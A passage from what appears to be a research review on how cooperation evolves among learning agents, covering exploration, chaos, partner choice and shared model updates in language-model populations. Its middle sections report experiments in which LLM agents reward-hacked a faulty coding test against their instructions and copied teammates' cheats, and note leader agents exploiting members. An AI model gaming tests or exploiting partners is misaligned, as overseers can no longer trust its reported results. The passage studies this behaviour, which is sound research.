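At a temperature of 0.1, so many defectors try cooperating that the population always escapes from defection. At a temperature of 1, agents explore so much that a third of them are defecting at any time.

Geng and colleagues found the same pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma where any defection ruins the environment for a while. With little exploration, only about half of the possible starting points led to cooperation. With moderate exploration, every starting point did, but too much exploration weakened cooperation again. A threshold calculated without exploration can therefore be wrong for agents that explore.

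Exploration doesn't always favour cooperation. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two hunters who earn 4 each by hunting a stag together. Hunting a hare always earns 3, and hunting the stag alone earns 1. If the hunters revise their choices one at a time and rarely make mistakes, they spend more than 99.9% of their time hunting hares. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to join in, so an occasional mistake easily disrupts it. Exploration helps cooperation in the active-linking example because cooperation there needs only 20% cooperators. If it needed well over half, exploration would probably favour defection.

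Each agent's partners are also learning. A single reinforcement learner is guaranteed to settle on a good policy only under certain assumptions, one of which is that its environment follows fixed rules. An agent's partners are part of its environment, so Garrido-Merchán concludes that this assumption holds if the partners are frozen but not if they also learn. In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, two agents play a guessing game in which one wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. The first agent's choices also determine when these roles swap. When the agents weighted future rewards heavily and didn't explore, their learning became chaotic, and changing the starting probabilities by 0.001 eventually led to very different behaviour. With some exploration, the agents settled down.

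Large steps can cause chaos as well. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares a biological model, an imitation rule and a learning algorithm that all follow the replicator equation when steps are tiny. It uses congestion games, in which an option pays less when more agents choose it, such as choosing between two busy sellers. The biological model always settled. With large steps, the imitation rule could settle, keep fluctuating or become chaotic, and the learning algorithm almost inevitably became chaotic. Agents that all rush to the less busy seller may therefore never reach a stable split between the two, even if the replicator equation predicts one.

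### Behaviour that depends on history and position

In the imitation models, an agent is either a cooperator or a defector, regardless of how many partners it has. An AI agent can cooperate while it has few partners and start exploiting them once it has many. Such a change would undermine the explanation of why cooperating hubs do well.

The income of the defecting hub described earlier fell from 25.5 to 8.5 once ten of its 15 cooperating neighbours had copied it. If the hub instead follows the rule "cooperate if you have up to ten partners, and defect if you have more", a neighbour with only four partners that copies this rule will keep cooperating. The hub can then go on earning 25.5, because the rule makes only hubs defect.

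There is some evidence that language-model agents behave differently in different positions. In the delegation simulations by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, leaders of large groups began exploiting members more often than leaders of groups of three to seven. The Spanish students showed no clear difference of this kind.

History causes a similar problem, because it allows too many possible rules for an evolutionary model to treat each one as a separate strategy. An agent that remembers both players' moves from the last round can face four situations, which allows $2^4 = 16$ rules. With a memory of two rounds, there are 16 situations and 65,536 rules. A language model can take the whole transcript into account, including promises, threats and apologies.

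The replicator equation also can't produce a new strategy, because a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero. Adding mutation or exploration solves this only for strategies that the modeller has listed. Language-model agents can come up with unlisted ones, as when candidates in Seyedin and colleagues' elections offered private deals in exchange for votes.

### Copying without success

Imitation rules assume that agents mostly copy what has worked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 language-model agents to test what they copy. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They could report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer to pass, which their instructions forbade. Such cheating is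 a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the code had been accepted or rejected. Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Of those that saw a teammate's cheating code that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

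Most agents also copied the cheat when the record labelled it as rejected, so the idea that agents copy success does not fully explain the results. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%.

Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copied cheats. An accepted cheat seems to signal that cheating is allowed, and any cheat, even a rejected one, shows how to pass the faulty test. The second reason explains why rejecting cheats did so little to prevent copying. Success still mattered, since agents copied the same code much more often when it was labelled "accepted", but copying didn't require it. Under the looser imitation rules, agents can also copy a less successful neighbour, but only as an occasional mistake.

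Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far a cheat could spread. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round, without labels. One agent in each network always cheated and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents said nothing, but only 12% when the honest agents gave warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

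These agents could not change neighbours, because Vaid assigned the ties and the agents had tools only for handling files, running tests and submitting work. The experiments therefore show how behaviour spreads along fixed ties, not what happens when agents can leave a neighbour that cheats.

Still, they suggest a weakness in Out-for-Tat. In the rewiring models, an agent that leaves a defector after one round loses only that round's payoff. But an agent that learns has also seen how to cheat by then, and may take the method to its next partner. Frequent partner change could then spread cheating instead of containing it. Cheating did reach somewhat more agents in networks with random ties than in clustered ones (34% against 26%), but Vaid's design had little power to detect such a difference. If seeing a cheat once is enough to learn cheating, agents need to know whom to avoid before they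 first meet, so reputations may protect them better than leaving quickly.

### Learning at several speeds

Berner and colleagues model a coevolving network with two coupled equations, one for the agents and one for the ties, so a single timescale ratio is enough to compare their speeds. However, a language-model agent can change at three speeds. Its behaviour can shift within a conversation as the transcript grows. Over a longer deployment, the agent or its owner may edit its notes and instructions. Eventually, the developer retrains or replaces the model.

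Suppose agents reconsider one tie a day, adjust their behaviour 100 times a day during conversations, and get a new model every 90 days. The ratio of tie changes to behaviour changes is 0.01 if we count adjustments during conversations, and 90 if we count only new models. The critical ratio in Santos and colleagues' simulation is 4, so the agents change ties too slowly for cooperation by the first measure but fast enough by the second. Which measure applies depends on whether agents start to defect because of adjustments during conversations or because of new models.

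Vaid measured how much cheating carries over from one of these speeds to the next. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect disappeared without the conversation, so restarting an agent might do more to stop this kind of cheating than giving it new partners.

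Retraining can change social behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), training rewarded a small language model only for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. If the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. If they were right 25% of the time or less, it ignored them.

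Soubki and colleagues tracked this change with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ shows whether an answer has a trait (such as following the suggestion), $T$ is the average level of the trait, and $\omega$ is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. If half of all answers follow the suggestion, and training makes these 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the share that follows it rises from 50% to 60%.

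Their estimates closely matched the measured changes, so evolutionary mathematics can describe even the training of a language model. But the equation can't predict an update, because $\omega$ is known only afterward. The selection also depends on the developer's reward, not on the payoffs agents get from each other. A model that learns to trust suggestions in training might also trust its partners too readily, even if this lowers its payoff in every game it plays with them.

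### Agents that change together

In most evolutionary models, each agent has its own strategy and changes it in response to its neighbours. Agents that run on the same model can all change at once when the developer updates it, whatever their neighbours are doing. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put nine language models in the same game on the same grid, cooperation differed markedly between models. Modified versions of a model also behaved differently from the original. An update could therefore change how much a whole population cooperates, even if the payoffs and ties stay the same.

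Suppose every agent in the active-linking example cooperates, and then an update turns 85% of them into defectors. The remaining 15% are below the 20% threshold, so their strategy will die out if agents copy those who earn more.

Independent changes would almost never have this effect. If each update to a shared model had a 1% chance of making 85% of agents defect, the population would fall below the threshold in about one update out of 100, and an average agent would have a 0.85% chance of changing per update. If 100 agents changed independently at that rate, about one would start defecting per update, and it would earn less than the cooperators and probably switch back. Even if every agent had a 50% chance of changing, the chance that more than 80 of the 100 would change at once would be about one in seven billion.

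Using several models reduces the risk. If two models each ran half of the agents, the same update to one of them would leave 57.5% cooperating. In this example, an update that makes 85% of a model's agents stop cooperating can push the population below the threshold only if that model runs more than 94% of all agents. This protection depends on the models reacting differently, so a mix of models that all copy cheats would offer much less of it. In Vaid's experiments, all the OpenAI models and two open models copied cheats that had been accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

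Shared updates can also restore cooperation. If everyone defects, cooperation can spread after an update turns only slightly more than 20% of agents into cooperators. Independent changes would rarely produce that many cooperators at once.

The threshold depends on higher-earning strategies spreading. Language-model agents don't automatically copy high earners, so after a bad update the population could stay at 15%. It would fall further if, for example, users dropped the agents that earned less. In Zimmermann and colleagues' model, a single defecting hub could set off an avalanche. Among language-model agents, one update could make all the hubs defect at once.

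### Which predictions survive

Modellers can reply that a model may correctly predict the direction of an effect even if it gets the mechanism wrong. For instance, the active-linking model correctly predicts that fast partner change helps Fan and colleagues' learners cooperate.

This is a reasonable defence, but a random guess about whether cooperation will rise or fall is right half the time. Agents can also match an overall result for the wrong reasons, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' language models did when they came close to the students' average cooperation. A prediction is more convincing if it holds for agents that make decisions in several different ways.

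By that standard, the best-supported prediction is that partner choice helps cooperation when agents can change partners quickly, tell who has cooperated and find a better partner. This prediction has held for imitators, reinforcement learners and people. The evidence for language models is weaker because Ren and colleagues' experiments did not separate the effect of partner choice from that of reputation.

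Fan and colleagues' learners cooperated even when ties hardly ever changed, which contradicts the prediction that slower partner change is always worse. The evidence also counts against the claim that hubs sustain cooperation. Hubs did not do so among the Spanish students on fixed networks, and Fan and colleagues' learners reached full cooperation even though their most consistent cooperators had relatively few ties for much of the run. There is better evidence that large hubs can be a sign that cooperators are scarce. This was true of both Santos and colleagues' imitators and Anastassacos and colleagues' learners, but researchers have not yet tested it on language models.

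The critical ratio of 4 and the 20% threshold don't carry over to AI agents, because each depends on the payoffs, the number of ties and how agents change their behaviour. Researchers would have to measure such values directly in AI agents, and again after each major update.
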